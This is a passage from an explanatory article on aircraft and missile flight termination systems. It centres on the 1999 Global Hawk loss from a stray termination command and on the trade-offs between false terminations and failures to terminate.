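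Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that the aircraft then shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its control surfaces for a spiral. It rolled onto its back at 400 miles per hour and dived into the desert, surprising the F-16 chase crew. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999) records that it fell inside the restricted area and injured nobody. The termination equipment worked correctly, but it destroyed a $45 million aircraft that had nothing wrong with it.

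Staff at Nellis were testing a transmitter to prepare for Global Hawk flights there the following month, according to Flight International (2000). Requiring "arm" before "terminate" protects against stray noise, but not against this test, because the aircraft received both commands and they were the correct ones for a Global Hawk.

The rules required ranges to coordinate frequencies only within one training area. Edwards and Nellis were in separate areas, so their staff did not have to coordinate in daily operations. The arrangement overlooked altitude. Over flat ground, and allowing for the usual bending of radio waves, a transmitter at ground level can reach an aircraft at height *h* metres from a distance of about

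*4.12 × √h kilometres*

The radio horizon is 161 kilometres away at 5,000 feet and 461 kilometres away at 41,000 feet. Norris put the source of the signal more than 250 kilometres away, so an aircraft would have had to be above about 12,000 feet to receive it. The Global Hawk was more than three times as high. Mountains would change these figures, but a higher aircraft would still receive signals from farther away.

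The Associated Press (1999) reported the investigators' explanation that the aircraft flew so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest, but Flight International says that no termination transmitter at Edwards was on. In either case, no signal from Edwards overrode the one from Nellis. A receiver for frequency-modulated signals generally follows the stronger of two transmissions. Norris places the aircraft about 75 kilometres from Edwards, and at that position the signal from an equally powerful transmitter at Edwards would have been about 11 times as strong as the one from Nellis.

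A stronger signal ensures that a receiver picks up genuine commands, but designing for reliable reception also makes the receiver more likely to pick up false ones. Today's standard requires a signal at least 12 decibels above the minimum for reliable operation, or about 16 times the minimum power. If a transmitter provides exactly this margin at 75 kilometres, an identical one could trigger the receiver from about 300 kilometres away.

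After the investigation, the Air Force changed its flight procedures and its termination method for the Global Hawk. An officer told the Associated Press that nobody was to blame and that the signal system was no longer in use. Air Force leaders also asked for a study of encrypted termination links in response to the findings. Aviation Week's *Global Hawk crash* concluded that unencrypted signals become riskier as aircraft fly higher.

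A second false termination followed in 2001, when an inadvertent destruct action ended an Army missile's flight about 55 seconds after launch, according to NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001). *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* cites both losses as reasons for developing an encrypted system. The 2025 standard includes tests for these enhanced receivers but still covers the older tone-based type.

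Encryption would have prevented the 1999 loss only if the two ranges had used different keys. Both were preparing to fly Global Hawks, so a key shared by every Global Hawk would not have helped. Ranges still need to coordinate frequencies. The lead range safety office now assigns the frequency after consulting all affected ranges, but someone first has to realise that a distant range is affected. NASA's summary of the accident calls Nellis an "uninvolved range", and everyone probably saw it that way on the morning of the flight.

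### False termination or failure to terminate

Doing without a termination system would prevent false terminations, but it could also let a stable aircraft that nobody can command travel a long way. The aircraft's glide distance is its altitude multiplied by its glide ratio, the distance it moves forward for each foot of height it loses. The figures below are invented.

| Aircraft | Altitude | Glide ratio | Distance |
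|---|---|---|---|
| Long-winged, engine off, flying level | 40,000 feet | 30 | 227 miles |
| Short-winged jet, engine off, flying level | 40,000 feet | 10 | 76 miles |
| Long-winged, after termination puts it into a spiral | 40,000 feet | 0.5 | 4 miles |

Wind changes these distances. If the first aircraft averages 200 miles per hour, a 50-mile-per-hour tailwind adds 57 miles. An aircraft whose engine is still running can fly much further. The formula also leaves out speed, which makes it useless for HTV-2. At about 6 kilometres per second, the glider had as much kinetic energy as it would take to lift it roughly 1,800 kilometres.

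Let *p* be the probability that an aircraft will endanger people unless the officer acts, *F* the harm from destroying a sound aircraft, and *M* the harm from letting a dangerous one continue. Termination does less expected harm than waiting if

*p > F ÷ (F + M)*

If *M* is 99 times *F*, the officer should terminate when *p* exceeds 1 per cent. At exactly that threshold, 99 out of 100 terminations would turn out to be unnecessary. The officer can still wait after the first sign of trouble if the aircraft is far from the boundary, because waiting then does little harm and may provide better information. The calculation matters most at the last safe moment, which came 2.4 miles from the town in the earlier example.

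Redundant equipment involves the same trade-off. Suppose each of two independent receivers fails to act on 1 in 100 genuine commands and triggers falsely on 1 in 1,000 flights.

| Rule | Failure to terminate when needed | False termination |
|---|---|---|
| Either receiver can terminate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 flights |
| Both receivers must agree | 1 in 50 | 1 in a million flights |

The council uses both rules. Redundant systems for radio commands must still work if one side fails. For automatic termination after a loss of power or signal, designers may connect the two sides so that neither acts unless both detect the loss. But requiring both sides to agree would probably not have saved the Global Hawk, because a valid command from Nellis could have reached both receivers at once.

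The standard is stricter about failures to terminate than about false terminations. It allows a single fault that could cause a false termination if the fault creates no unacceptable safety risk and the aircraft's operator formally accepts the possible loss of the mission. That is reasonable over an empty range, less so with a chase aircraft nearby, and unworkable for a crewed rocket. NASA (2023) warns that companies are adapting termination units from uncrewed rockets for crewed ones, and that these units lack the controls against inadvertent activation that a crew needs.

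### Human and automatic decisions

Automatic termination suits an aircraft as fast and distant as HTV-2. In the 4.25 seconds allowed in the example above, HTV-2 would have travelled about 25 kilometres, and a ground command can reach a glider in mid-Pacific only if a ship, aircraft or satellite relays it. Onboard logic avoids both problems. If it has no radio command path, it also cannot receive a termination signal from another test range.

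A human officer can use information that the rules don't cover. If the tracking display suddenly shows a false position 3 miles outside the aircraft's boundary, the officer can check another radar or ask the chase pilot, whereas an automatic system may destroy the aircraft. But the officer may also hesitate and, like the safety pilots described earlier, may be slow to recognise a rare emergency after many uneventful flights. Human control also did not prevent the 1999 loss, because the people who sent the command did not know that an aircraft was receiving it.

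In current US practice, an autonomous termination system compares the vehicle's behaviour with limits fixed before the flight, so it need not use machine learning. The council allows such a system to supplement the radio command, but replacing the command requires specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. The software must be independently verified, and redundant units must not share a credible software fault that could disable them all.

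Autonomous systems also need at least two independent tracking sources, such as satellite positioning and inertial sensors, with no gaps longer than three seconds. A disagreement between two sources can show that one is wrong, but not which one. Designers must then choose between ending the flight, which may destroy a sound aircraft, and continuing with a position that may be wrong. A third source could settle many disagreements, and the standard allows extra inputs from the vehicle's own guidance system, with their weight decided case by case.

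Commercial space launches have a separate approval process. FAA guidance in the Federal Register (2025) describes a way to show that a reduced-reliability termination system is acceptable for a single-use vehicle safety system. The guidance does not cover the software in automated termination units, so applicants who use one need another way to justify the software that makes the termination decision.
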